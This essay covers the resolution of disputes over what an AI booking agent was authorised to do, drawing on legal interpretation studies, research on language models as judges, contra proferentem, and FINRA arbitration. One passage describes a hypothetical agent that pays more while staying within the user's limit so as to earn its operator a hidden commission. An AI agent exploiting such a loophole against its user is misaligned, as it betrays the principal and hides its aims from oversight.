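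Barrett and Gorsuch disagreed about why the doctrine exists. According to Lawfare, she treats it as part of reading a text in context, while he defends it as protecting a constitutional value. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc v. Trump* uses the babysitter to explain the view that Gorsuch was criticising. Barrett's argument is relevant to a flight booking, though the survey result is evidence against it. Gorsuch's has little bearing there, because no constitution divides power between a traveller and a booking agent.

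### Rules whose words and purpose conflict

Legal philosophers have long argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ambulance on its way to an injured jogger is a vehicle, but keeping it out would not serve any likely purpose of the rule.

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) asked people whether someone had broken a rule in cases where the rule's text and purpose conflicted. Both affected people's answers, but text had the stronger effect. Conditions that encouraged spontaneous judgment rather than analysis increased the influence of purpose and reduced that of text.

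*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants. People in 15 countries tended to follow the letter of a rule over its spirit, though how strongly they did so varied widely between countries. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. Playing a game that rewarded pairs of participants for giving the same answer without communicating also made them more literal.

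AP2's verifiers are in much the same position as those players, since they have to reach the same result without discussing what the user wanted. The game therefore offers some support for judging signed mandates literally. Given the difference between experts and laypeople, a panel of lawyers may also judge the Lisbon operator more leniently than a panel of travellers would.

The operator could cite these studies in its dispute with the user, but they would not help it much. A park rule is addressed to strangers, who owe the park only compliance. An agent has agreed to act for the principal and owes a duty of loyalty. Participants were also judging whether someone had broken a rule, not whether someone had authority. Many people would probably say both that the Lisbon agent broke no instruction and that the user never agreed to a flight that missed the talk.

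### Loopholes

A child whose parent says "put the tablet down" may lay it on the table and carry on watching. Bridgers and colleagues studied such loopholes in *Loopholes: A window into value alignment and the communication of meaning* and found that adults reliably distinguish them from both compliance and refusal. Adults also expect people to use loopholes mostly when their goals conflict with those of the person asking and open refusal would have bad consequences for them.

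That description fits an operator with a hidden commission better than a careless agent. In Riedl and Desai's example, the agent that pays $450 instead of $425 stays within the $500 limit while pursuing its operator's interests. Ordinary people would probably recognise this as a loophole if they knew about the commission, so a panel should see evidence of the commission. The Lisbon agent had no apparent goal of its own, and a panel that called its booking a loophole might just be annoyed about the missed talk.

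### Recovering what a document leaves out

Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2024) argues that language models could help courts read contracts. One objection was that nobody could check the answers, since there is no agreed record of what a contract means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, argues that a model can write a persuasive legal argument without having done any legal reasoning, so the argument's persuasiveness doesn't show that the answer is sound.

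Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, responded with a test that has known correct answers. For each of three real contracts, they hid one clause from readers and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes.

One contract was between a rapper and the agency that booked his European tour. In the invented dispute, he slips and falls shortly before a show and has to cancel it, but the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitles the agency to the commission unless its gross negligence caused the cancellation. Only 32% of lay readers chose the right outcome, while the leading models did so more than 90% of the time.

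The table gives the results across all three contracts.

| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 lay readers | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | About 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |
| The same models, given only the contract's title | 68% |
| The same models, with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

For two of the three contracts, the models scored at least as well from the title alone as they did with the text, presumably because the hidden clauses were fairly standard. For the rapper's contract, their accuracy fell almost to chance without the text, so they must have been using it.

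Arbel and Hoffman then hid clauses in 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models identified 87% of them. They got about 94% right when the clause matched the usual market or legal default, but only about 60% when it departed from it. (Another model had sorted the clauses into these groups, so the split is approximate.)

This is a serious limitation for judging mandates. A good model will probably recognise that most travellers want to arrive before their own talk. It may miss that a particular traveller wants to land two days early to get over jet lag, much as it may misread a contract with an unusual clause. Disputes are likely to involve unusual wishes more often than ordinary bookings do, so a model may have the most trouble with the cases it is asked to judge.

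Both parties had also negotiated and signed the hidden clauses. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their test provides little evidence about points on which the parties disagreed. The Lisbon user and the operator never agreed on an arrival time, so a model has no missing clause to recover.

Arbel has also tested models on judgments of reasonableness. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) covers three studies, on negligence, consent obtained by lying, and how laypeople read contracts. The models reproduced the direction of human judgments in all three. For example, both the models and the human participants gave social norms more weight than economic costs when judging negligence. But the models often exaggerated or understated the size of an effect. They may be good enough for predicting which of two approval screens users will find clearer, but relying on them is riskier when a dispute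 depends on whether 40% or 60% of people would accept a reading.

### Changing the question

A reference model is not much use if its answer depends on who words the question. Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of the five scenarios in Arbel and Hoffman's first paper. The models' judgments varied considerably with the phrasing, and also with the model and the method of extracting an answer. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may have been justified. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed that subtle edits to questions a federal judge had put to chatbots could produce the opposite answers.

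In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 short disputes over insurance cover. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues had already collected answers to these disputes from more than 1,300 people. Each model got each question in nine forms with the same substance. For example, one form asked whether the policyholder was covered, another whether the policyholder was *not* covered, and another which of two listed options was right.

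Models reached the same verdict each time in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. When asked the basic yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts.

These figures understate how consistent the better models were. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all nine wordings in only five disputes, but it did so on at least seven of the nine in 125 disputes. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether someone disagrees that a policyholder is not covered. Most of the models were small or had received little training beyond predicting text, because the researchers were testing whether training on vast amounts of English is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning.

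GPT-4 can interpret a text differently from most people. In one insurance dispute, the policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, while only 17% of people thought she was covered.

GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83% of the disputes when the researchers used the wording that worked best and a cut-off they had fitted to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. Purushothama and colleagues think an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of such a tool.

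Martinez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, draws a more favourable conclusion about models from similar numbers. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases, and models predicted how people would read a text about as well as human judges did. The disagreement is mainly about what to compare a model with. A model is a poor substitute for a survey of ordinary readers, but it may do no worse than one judge guessing how those readers would understand a text. In a dispute over a 389-euro fare, the alternative is often a customer service employee who has ten minutes for the case.

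### Which findings hold for newer models

Sensitivity to wording is probably less of a problem now. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) ran a similar insurance test on GPT-5 and found that its answers were relatively stable across wordings when it reasoned first. Its agreement with people was still poor. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so a dispute body would need to test the model it planned to use.

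In some tests, language models gave different answers when asked the same question again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of legal cases and asked who should win. The models did not always name the same party when the identical prompt was repeated.

The mismatch with people also appears in larger groups of models. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models to put numbers on what is reasonable in 25 legal situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered the same questions. (The other half gave the ideal number instead.)

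The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less. On the landlord question, for instance, nearly all of them answered 24 hours. The spread of answers differed measurably between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions. The overall distribution differed on 23, although the gap was very large on only four.

The models also tended to favour companies and governments. The median model thought it reasonable for a carmaker to spend 5% of its profits on extra safety features, compared with 15% for the median person. It would let an employer stop a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, while the median person allowed six. The researchers gave the models almost no context and told them not to explain their reasoning, so the same models might do better with a full case file. Still, an operator is usually a company and a user usually isn't, so it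 would be sensible to check a model for this bias before it decides disputes between them.

Models can also be more faithful to legal rules than judges are. Spamann and Klöhn gave American federal judges an appeal to decide and found that a legally irrelevant change in the defendant's identity shifted the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision by 45 percentage points. A weak precedent had no detectable effect. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT, whose decisions were affected by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant. Decision-makers should be indifferent to who the parties are, but a model that relies heavily on formal rules may not be a good guide to what a traveller's assistant would have understood.

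### When both readings are reasonable

Under the reasonable-interpretation rule, the agent's reading doesn't have to be the most common one. Many of these experiments score models on whether they match a majority or find a single right answer, so a model can do well on them and still be bad at recognising a second reasonable reading.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left a point open, two examiners read them one way and the third another, and both readings were coherent. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the range of the two who agreed. If a dispute body chose its model by agreement with most of the examiners, it would get one that overlooks the third examiner's reading.

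*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises the assumption behind such questions, that a disputed text has one correct meaning. A model asked what Livingston's letter meant might have answered "a single cargo of about 500 tons". That could well be the better reading, but Livingston's agents would still deserve to win.

The dispute body should ask whether a competent agent with the same information could have read the instruction as this agent did. It can compare a reference model's answer with how a human panel splits. If 70% of people read "14–16 May" as conference dates and 30% read it as travel dates, a good reference model should report that both readings are common rather than report 100% confidence in the first.

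### What a reference model would have to show

A model's reading of an instruction should carry weight in a dispute only if someone has compared the model with human panels on similar cases. For a booking agent, those cases should be real travel requests, with the calendars and flight lists the agent could see. Insurance disputes are not similar enough. The cases should include many unusual wishes, since models do worst on those. The panels should not know how each trip turned out.

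A human panel may cost less than people expect. Patel and colleagues paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes, or about $1.40 each. At that rate, 30 people would cost $42, before the survey platform's fees and the work of preparing the questions. Reading a request, a calendar and a list of flights might take about as long, so for a dispute over 389 euros, it could be simpler to ask 30 people than to argue about whether a model is a good substitute for them.

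The model's answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded. The dispute body could ask whether the booking was within the mandate and whether it was outside it, swap the order of the options, and run each version several times. It should decide in advance how much inconsistency it will tolerate, because otherwise either side can keep rewording the question until it gets the answer it wants. Arbel and Hoffman would require a party that relies on a model to disclose the version, the prompt, the system instructions and any tools the model could use. The other side can then run its own test. If reasonable changes in wording reverse the answer, the dispute body should disregard the model's reading.

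The hardest requirement is independence from the agent under judgment. In the test with 119 contracts, all six models missed the same five clauses, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. Suppose two models each have an error rate *p* of 13%, roughly the average in that test, and a correlation *r* of 0.54. When one of them is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is:

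*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = 0.13 + 0.54 × 0.87 ≈ 0.60

If the models' errors were independent, the chance would be only 13%. A second model would therefore miss most of the first one's mistakes, even if a different company had built it. Using several models doesn't solve this, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that a panel of models allows replication more than independent verification.

The operator should not choose the reference model alone, and the reference model should not come from the same family as the operator's agent. The reference model can be tested directly on bookings that human panels have already judged to be misreadings by that agent. If it accepts most of them, its approval of the 13:00 flight is very weak evidence that the booking fell within the mandate.

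## Resolving what is left against the drafter

A dispute body can work through the words, the context and the purpose of a mandate and still have two good readings left. Contract law's old tie-breaker, *contra proferentem*, is to choose the reading that is worse for whoever supplied the words.

The original Lisbon dispute doesn't need a tie-breaker, because the talk in the calendar points fairly clearly to one answer. But suppose the user was not giving a talk and had connected no calendar, and the agent booked a 389-euro flight that landed at 20:00 on 14 May, after the first day's sessions had ended. The booking was acceptable if "14–16 May" meant the days the user was willing to travel, but if it meant the days the user wanted to spend at the conference, the agent should have booked the evening flight on 13 May. The result may then depend on who wrote the dates and where they wrote them.

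### The rule in contract and consumer law

Section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* contains the usual American version of the rule. When a term has several reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that "operates against the party who supplies the words" or from whom the document otherwise comes. In New York, according to vLex's *Construction Against The Draftsman*, courts should use the rule only after every other aid to interpretation has failed. They apply it mainly to standard forms, against the party that supplied the form, and to ambiguous offers, which they read as the accepting party did.

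Resolving doubts against the drafter gives less help to businesses that negotiate their contracts. In New York, the rule should not control a negotiated contract. Richards, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that in 2017 the English Court of Appeal suggested restricting the rule's effect in commercial contracts.

Consumers get more protection. Article 5 of the EU's Unfair Terms Directive, in the text on EUR-Lex (2022), requires written terms "offered to the consumer" to be in plain, intelligible language, and gives the consumer the benefit of any doubt about their meaning. Section 69 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* is wider. If a term in a consumer contract could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails, and the section does not mention who wrote the term. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Technical note* (2026) explains that the Act's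 rules on fairness and transparency also cover negotiated terms. A British consumer may therefore get the favourable reading even of a term they proposed themselves.

Both consumer rules have an exception for proceedings to stop a business from using a term. Without that exception, a business could presumably defend a misleading term by pointing to the harmless reading a court would give it.

### Lamps Plus v. Varela

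Construction against the drafter is not mainly a way to find out what anyone meant, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Lamps Plus, Inc. v. Varela* (2019) on that point. In 2016 a hacker tricked an employee of Lamps Plus, a lighting retailer, into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 colleagues. One of them, Frank Varela, sued on behalf of the group, although he had signed an agreement to arbitrate his disputes with the company. The agreement was unclear about whether employees could arbitrate as a group. The Ninth Circuit read the ambiguity against Lamps Plus, which had written the agreement, and allowed group arbitration.

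The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the rule applies only when a court cannot discern what the parties intended, and then settles the matter on public policy grounds, chiefly the parties' relative bargaining strength. He held that such a rule could not supply the consent that federal arbitration law requires.

Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the rule was more closely tied to what the parties agreed to. A drafter who knows the rule has a reason to state its wishes clearly, so that the other party can see them and agree. The other party also tends to read an ambiguous form in its own favor, so interpreting the form that way usually matches what that party expected.

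The decision concerns only group arbitration, but Roberts's reasoning suggests a sensible limit for mandates. A tie-breaker can fairly settle who pays for a badly timed flight, but it is a poor basis for finding that a user agreed to a fundamentally different kind of commitment, such as the 24,000-franc sponsorship in Yao's Davos example, however vague the user's instructions were.

### The stronger version in insurance

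Courts apply the rule earlier and more forcefully in insurance law. Albert's *National Survey of Insurance Contract Rules of Interpretation* quotes Alaska decisions that read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and that protect what a layperson would reasonably have expected from the policy. A 1987 Arizona decision goes further, with special rules for some standard terms that a court does not find ambiguous but a customer could not understand.

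The New York Appellate Digest's *Ambiguity Should Have Been Resolved Against the Insurer* describes a case about whether a snowmobile, the only vehicle the policy covered, was a "motor vehicle". The court found the term ambiguous and decided against the insurer. Courts apply this rule "even when the insured is a commercial party", according to a 1982 decision quoted in Robins Kaplan's *Resolving Ambiguities in Insurance Policy Language*. But *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* points out that insurers still win very often, including in disputes over allegedly ambiguous terms.

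An operator's form is much like an insurance policy. One side writes it for thousands of customers, who have little reason to study the wording until something goes wrong. There is a decent case for applying the insurance version of the rule when an operator relies on an exclusion, such as a term disclaiming responsibility for arrival times.

### The version in agency law

Agency law puts the risk of ambiguity on the principal. Livingston chose the words of his sugar order, so he had to accept his agents' reasonable reading of it. He could have written more clearly, which is close to the reasoning behind section 206.

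But this version is harsher on the principal because it is not a last resort. The agent's reading has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be as good as the principal's. In the user's sentence, "14–16 May" reads more naturally as conference dates, so a court looking for the best reading would choose that one without needing to resolve any ambiguity against the user. An agent that took them for travel dates might still be protected.

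The duty to ask makes this rule less harsh, so a user who writes careless instructions runs less risk with an AI agent than Livingston did with a firm in Mauritius.

### Who supplied the words?

When an operator's software has rewritten a user's request, the user wrote the original, but the software wrote the version that the user approved.

An old treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *The Rule Contra Proferentem Continued* describes two tests for identifying the drafter. Under the first, which many decisions apply, the drafter is the party that actually prepared the term. Under the second, the document itself must show whose language it is, and oral evidence on the point is inadmissible.

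These tests can give opposite answers for an AI agent's mandate, because the agent drafts the mandate but, once signed, it looks like the user's own statement of what they want. In an earlier version of the protocol, described in AP2's *Core Concepts*, the mandate also includes the agent's understanding of the user's prompt. The better test here is who actually prepared the words, and the operator's logs should make it easy to apply.

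The user also can't see the instructions the agent follows when it writes. The technical blog ArthurChiao quotes a sample prompt for a shopping agent that uses AP2. Under this prompt, the agent must have the user confirm a summary that leaves out anything the user said about price, which the agent uses only to filter its recommendations. A user who had typed "under 400 euros" would be confirming a summary without that limit. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that control over an agent is spread across the model, hidden prompts, tools and safety filters, none of which the user can see or change.

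Janzen, in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, asks how the traditional rules would apply to contracts that AI drafts. Section 206 gives a fairly simple answer because it refers to the party who supplies the words. The operator showed the user the summary, so the operator supplied its words, even if none of its employees wrote them and another company built the model.

The operator may reply that the agent acts for the user, so the agent's words are the user's. The airline can reasonably use this argument to treat the mandate as coming from the user's side and read any ambiguity in it against the user, but the operator can't, because it would be blaming its customer for the operator's own drafting.

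### Lisbon with four drafters

The table uses the flight that landed at 20:00, in the case where there is no talk, no calendar and nothing else to show what the dates meant.

| Source of the words | What the user wrote or approved | Likely result between user and operator |
|---|---|---|
| The user, typing freely | "Get me to the Lisbon conference, 14–16 May" | The operator wins if the agent's reading was reasonable and it had a good excuse for not asking |
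| The operator's form | A box labelled "Dates", where the user enters 14–16 May | The user wins |
| The agent's summary | "Lisbon conference trip, 14–16 May. Shall I book?" | The user wins |
| A merchant's template | The airline's field "Period", which the agent fills in and the user approves | The user probably wins, because the operator chose to use the template |

A user in Britain who wrote the request in their own words might still try to rely on section 69, but would have to show that the request was a term of the contract with the operator and not just an instruction given under it. The EU rule would not help, because nobody offered those words to the user.

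The user chose the dates on the form, but the operator chose the ambiguous label. The operator could have removed the ambiguity by changing "Dates" to "Conference dates". In liability insurance, according to Open Casebook, how easily the insurer could have removed an ambiguity is a factor in deciding what the term means.

The summary resembles an offer that the user accepted, so under the New York approach it takes the user's meaning.

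Open Casebook also has an exercise in which a customer asks insurer A to use a clause from insurer B's policy, and the clause turns out to be ambiguous. Because the customer asked for the clause, it is debatable whether the ambiguity should still count against insurer A. The Lisbon user never asked for the airline's template, so the case against the operator is stronger. The user's claim against the airline would fail, though, if the finished order plainly gave an arrival time of 20:00.

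The form in the original example is a harder case than any of these. The user wrote "14–16 May" next to "conference", and the operator's software turned this into "travel date 14–16 May". That line is clear, so it contains no ambiguity to resolve against the operator. The doubt is about whether the user's sentence or the form records the mandate. A dispute body could treat the two as one set of conflicting instructions and resolve the conflict against the operator, whose software created it. But this stretches the rule, which is about choosing between the meanings of a term.

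Correcting the form may be a better remedy. Under section 155 of the contracts Restatement, a court may reform a document that fails to express an agreement because both parties were mistaken about its contents or effect. The user would argue that the operator had accepted the request as written, and that both sides then treated the form as an accurate record of it. A user who skimmed the form could still succeed, because under section 157 failing to discover the facts bars this claim only if the fault amounts to a lack of good faith and fair dealing. Section 155 protects third parties such as good-faith purchasers, and the airline would probably keep its fare.

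The corrected form would have allowed the evening flight on 13 May, so the operator could no longer defend the late arrival by saying that the user had ruled out travelling the day before.

### Clearer forms or longer ones

The best argument for the rule is that the operator can easily prevent the problem. It receives every complaint about its date box and can change the label once for everybody, whereas each user may see the box only a few times. The rule also gives the operator a reason to show users how it has interpreted their requests before it spends their money. FBT Gibbons argues that someone has to bear the burden of translating broad requests into specific purchases, and that this burden may fall on whoever is best placed to reconstruct how the translation was made.

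British operators have another reason to be careful. Lewis Silkin's *CMA's new unfair contract terms guidance is here* (2026) notes that the regulator can now use its consumer enforcement powers to fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

But an operator can also protect itself by adding definitions. It could define "travel date" as "the scheduled local date of departure of the first flight segment" and add thirty more definitions like it. It would then win more disputes without any user understanding the form better. Lewis Silkin's *The CMA's new draft guidance on unfair terms* (2026) reports that the CMA recognised in its draft that most consumers do not read standard terms thoroughly, and that design and timing can heavily affect what they understand. A dispute body should therefore judge clarity by the screen the user saw, and give little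 credit for a definition in the terms of service.

The rule can also reward carelessness. Someone who fills in an ambiguous box without thinking gets the same benefit as someone who studied it and honestly misunderstood. This seems tolerable as long as the rule remains a tie-breaker, because careless users are still held to clear terms and often to what they typed.

The complaint that the rule disregards what people meant is harder to answer. Suppose the user enters 14–16 May in the box labelled "Dates", and this time the agent books the evening flight on 13 May. The user objects because they had a birthday dinner that night. The conference-dates reading now favours the operator, so the dispute body adopts the travel-dates reading. The same entry is now read the opposite way because the agent picked a different flight.

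The operator loses in both cases, and its only real protection is to write a clearer label or ask the user a question. That gives operators a reasonable incentive, but it is an odd way to decide what somebody authorised. Dispute bodies should be slow to conclude that two readings are equally plausible, particularly if the user's earlier messages or bookings suggest what the dates meant.

### How much an approval counts

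Operators will often point out that the user approved the wording. AP2's earlier documentation distinguishes two kinds of mistaken purchase. In the first, the agent selects blue shoes instead of red and the user approves a final order that shows the blue pair. The key evidence is then the signed order. In the second, the agent buys an item that the user hasn't approved and that violates the signed mandate, and the key evidence is the mismatch between the mandate and the order. AP2 offers this only as a guide and leaves liability to the payment networks.

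In the Lisbon booking, the user approved a list of limits and never saw the flight, yet the flight matches the list, so the booking fits neither description. AP2 describes the approval screen as a place to obtain informed consent, but how well the screen informs the user depends on what the agent drafted.

An approval should bind the user to what the screen made clear, but it should not turn the operator's words into the user's. Otherwise, every operator could escape the rule by adding an "Approve" button. According to a recital to the EU directive, also on EUR-Lex, consumers should "actually be given an opportunity" to examine all the terms. The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has a useful yardstick in its average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

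An observant user who approves "Arrives Lisbon 20:00, 14 May" has accepted that arrival time and has little reason to complain about missing the first day. The same user might approve "Travel date 14–16 May" without realising that it rules out flying the evening before. "I won't look at flights on 13 May" makes that clear, and a user who approves it should normally be taken to have accepted the restriction.

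An approval is also better evidence if the user could edit each line than if they could only accept the whole list or abandon the booking. A user who changes "14–16 May" to "13–16 May" has supplied those dates and can't later read them against the operator. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether, under American rules on errors in electronic transactions, an agent's purchase is final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long that chance should last. It describes the effect of these rules as largely untested.

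## What securities arbitration shows

American stockbrokers act for millions of customers, and a large, long-established arbitration system decides most of their disputes. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, writes many of the brokers' rules and runs the forum that hears most customers' claims. JD Supra's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum* explains that a dispute goes there if the customer signed an arbitration agreement or asks for arbitration. Brokerage firms put such an agreement in nearly every account contract, so few disputes reach a court.

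### Permission and purpose

A customer who complains "I never agreed to that trade" is alleging unauthorised trading, which is a question of actual authority. Brokers usually get permission for one trade at a time, often by phone, but a customer can give a broker discretion to choose trades.

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires a customer to grant discretion in writing and name the individual who will have it. The firm must accept the account in writing, then promptly approve each discretionary order and review the account often to catch trading that is excessive for the customer's resources.

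As an exception to the rule, a broker may decide when to buy and at what price without written authority if the customer has ordered a definite amount of a specified security. "Buy 200 shares of Ford when the price looks right" meets this condition, but "Buy some car shares" does not, because it leaves the broker to choose the company and the number. The permission ends at the close of the business day unless the customer signs and dates a longer one.

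Rule 3260 is stricter than agency law. A customer who tells a broker over lunch to "do whatever you think best" has probably given actual authority, but the broker breaks the rule by acting on it without written authorization. A breach therefore doesn't prove that a trade was outside the mandate, though it leaves the broker without the best evidence that the trade was within it.

A customer who complains "I agreed, but you should never have suggested it" is alleging that the trade was unsuitable. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile. The profile includes the customer's age, finances, objectives, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied where the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest does, which is for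 recommendations to individuals for personal purposes. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation, and not to put its own interest first.

Both rules test whether an authorized trade served the customer's purpose. The customer agreed to the trade, so it binds them and the seller keeps the money. The broker may still have to compensate the customer, because the trade did not serve the aims the customer had recorded. The user's claim against the operator in the Lisbon case is similar, but the operator could argue that nobody told its agent to open the calendar. Rule 2111, by contrast, requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to ascertain the customer's profile, including their aims, before recommending anything.

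The purpose test applies even when a broker trades without consulting the customer. FINRA's *Quantitative Suitability* (2018) cites a disciplinary decision that treats discretionary and unauthorised trades as implicitly recommended, so a single trade can be unauthorised and also fail the purpose test.

### A case from account form to award

Suppose a retired teacher opens an account with $95,000. The account form records that her objective is income, her risk tolerance is low, and she will need $10,000 for a new roof. Over eight months, her broker makes 20 purchases of $15,000 each and 20 sales, and charges $300 commission on every trade. She agrees to nearly all of them by phone. While she is on holiday, he buys shares in a small biotech company without asking her, and later sells them for $9,000, again without asking. When she closes the account, she has withdrawn the roof money and has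 $62,000 left.

The account form is the customer's best evidence because it recorded her aims before anyone had lost money. It is less reliable if the broker filled it in and she signed it without reading it, so if "speculation" had been ticked, the arbitrators would want to know who ticked it.

The order records show when the broker placed each trade and usually whether he or the customer proposed it. The suitability rules cover only recommendations, so a broker has a reason to record a doubtful trade as the customer's idea. The phone log may be more useful for the biotech shares, because if it lists no call to the customer before the purchase, the broker will struggle to show that she agreed.

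The firm also sent her regular account statements and a confirmation after each trade. These records show what she could have known about the trading and when. She complains to the firm without success, then files a claim with FINRA. She alleges that the biotech trades were unauthorised and that the trading as a whole was unsuitable and excessive.

The firm will probably argue first that she ratified the trade by staying silent. Many account agreements require a customer to object in writing within a short period, such as ten days, and she didn't. But silence normally ratifies a trade only if the customer knew the important facts, and arbitrators may also ask whether she understood that she could reject it. If she phoned the broker after her holiday and he told her to give the shares a month to recover, her silence during that month is weak evidence that she accepted the trade. An experienced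 investor who read the confirmation and waited to see whether the price rose would have a much weaker case.

Even if she ratified the biotech purchase, that would not make it suitable. Ratification supplies only the missing permission, and a suitability claim can succeed even when the customer gave permission from the start. Her silence is also a weak defense against the claim of excessive trading, because each confirmation showed her a $300 commission but not that the total would reach $12,000.

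The firm may then argue waiver. Firms sometimes ask active customers to sign a letter saying they are comfortable with the amount of trading, and she may have signed one. The letter is evidence of what she wanted, but it doesn't release the firm from its duties. Brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities under Rule 2111, and section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act voids agreements to waive compliance with rules such as Regulation Best Interest.

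The firm could also argue that she was a sophisticated customer who made her own decisions, but this defence is weaker than it used to be. FINRA's rule on excessive trading once applied only if the broker controlled the account, either formally or because the customer routinely followed advice they could not evaluate. FINRA did not want customers to have to admit that they lacked this ability, and FINRA (2020) proposed removing the control requirement. The change took effect that June. Experience is still relevant to whether a customer had speculative aims, but a retired economics teacher can still want a steady income.

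If the case doesn't settle, the two sides choose arbitrators, usually three for a large claim, from lists that FINRA supplies. They exchange documents and present their witnesses. The arbitrators then issue an award, which may give the teacher all, some or none of the amount claimed.

### Measuring excessive trading

Each of the teacher's trades might have been acceptable by itself, so arbitrators need a way to judge the whole series. Two common measures are:

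*turnover* = total purchases ÷ average monthly investment

*cost-to-equity ratio* = commissions and other costs ÷ average net equity

The average monthly investment is the average of the customer's net investment at the end of each month, excluding loans. The net investment was $95,000 for the first four months and $85,000 for the next four, after the withdrawal for the roof, so the average is $90,000. The broker bought $300,000 of securities, which gives a turnover of 3.33 in eight months, or 5 a year.

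Suppose her average equity, meaning the value of the account minus any loans, was $80,000. The $12,000 in commissions is 15% of that, or 22.5% a year. Her investments would have had to return 22.5% a year just to cover the commissions.

A turnover of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, according to FINRA. Her costs are over that level and her turnover is under it. Decided cases suggest that her turnover was still too high for someone with her aims:

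| Annual turnover | Customer's objectives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Highly speculative, with money to withstand losses | Not excessive |
| 3.21 | Conservative | Excessive |
| 2.10 | Conservative | Supported a finding of excessive trading |

A verifier with a fixed limit of six would have stopped the first customer's trading and allowed the other two. Arbitrators can do better because they compare the number with what the customer wanted. They can also find trading excessive without using either ratio, from a pattern of selling investments, buying others and soon selling those too.

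Excessive trading can be proved without showing a guilty state of mind, which is required only for churning, its fraudulent version. That could be useful for judging AI agents, whose motives are hard to establish. Excessive trading is still common enough among human brokers that FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS* includes excessive series of recommended trades among its findings about firms.

### How much the customer lost

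The teacher's loss depends on what would have happened without the misconduct, and arbitrators can calculate it in several ways.

| Method | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-pocket loss | $95,000 deposited − $10,000 withdrawn − $62,000 left | $23,000 |
| Comparison with a suitable portfolio | $88,638 − $62,000 | $26,638 |
| Return of trading costs | 40 × $300 | $12,000 |
| Reversal of the biotech trades only | $15,000 − $9,000 + $600 commission | $6,600 |

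Reversing the trades suits a claim of unauthorised trading, because the customer never agreed to that risk. Returning the costs suits a claim of excessive trading if the investments themselves were reasonable. The out-of-pocket method is simple, but it also makes the broker pay for losses any investor would have suffered in a falling market.

Comparison with a suitable portfolio avoids this problem. In the table, such a portfolio is assumed to grow by 2% in each of the two four-month periods. If it had instead fallen by 10% in each period, she would have ended with $67,950, and her damages would be only $5,950. The two sides will argue about which portfolio was suitable, and each can look for one whose returns happened to favor its case.

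Arbitrators can add interest and sometimes legal fees. Punitive damages are rare. *FINRA Arbitration In 2026 And Beyond*, a law firm's review, puts them at about 3% of all awards from March 1988 to December 2025.

### The figures for 2026

From January to September 2026, customers filed 1,394 of the 2,010 new cases, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, according to FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics*. Most of the rest were disputes within the industry. The shares of customer filings in the table are approximate because FINRA counts allegations when a claim is served, not when it is filed. A case can include several allegations.

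| Customer cases, January–September 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged negligence | 1,015 | 73% of customer filings |
| Alleged breach of fiduciary duty | 971 | 70% |
| Alleged unsuitability | 604 | 43% |
| Alleged breach of Regulation Best Interest | 445 | 32% |
| Alleged unauthorised trading | 155 | 11% |
| Decided by arbitrators | 238 | 20% of customer cases closed |
| Customer won damages | 58 | 24% of those decided |
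| Decided after a regular hearing | 128 | 54% of those decided |
| Customer won damages at a regular hearing | 37 | 29% of those hearings |

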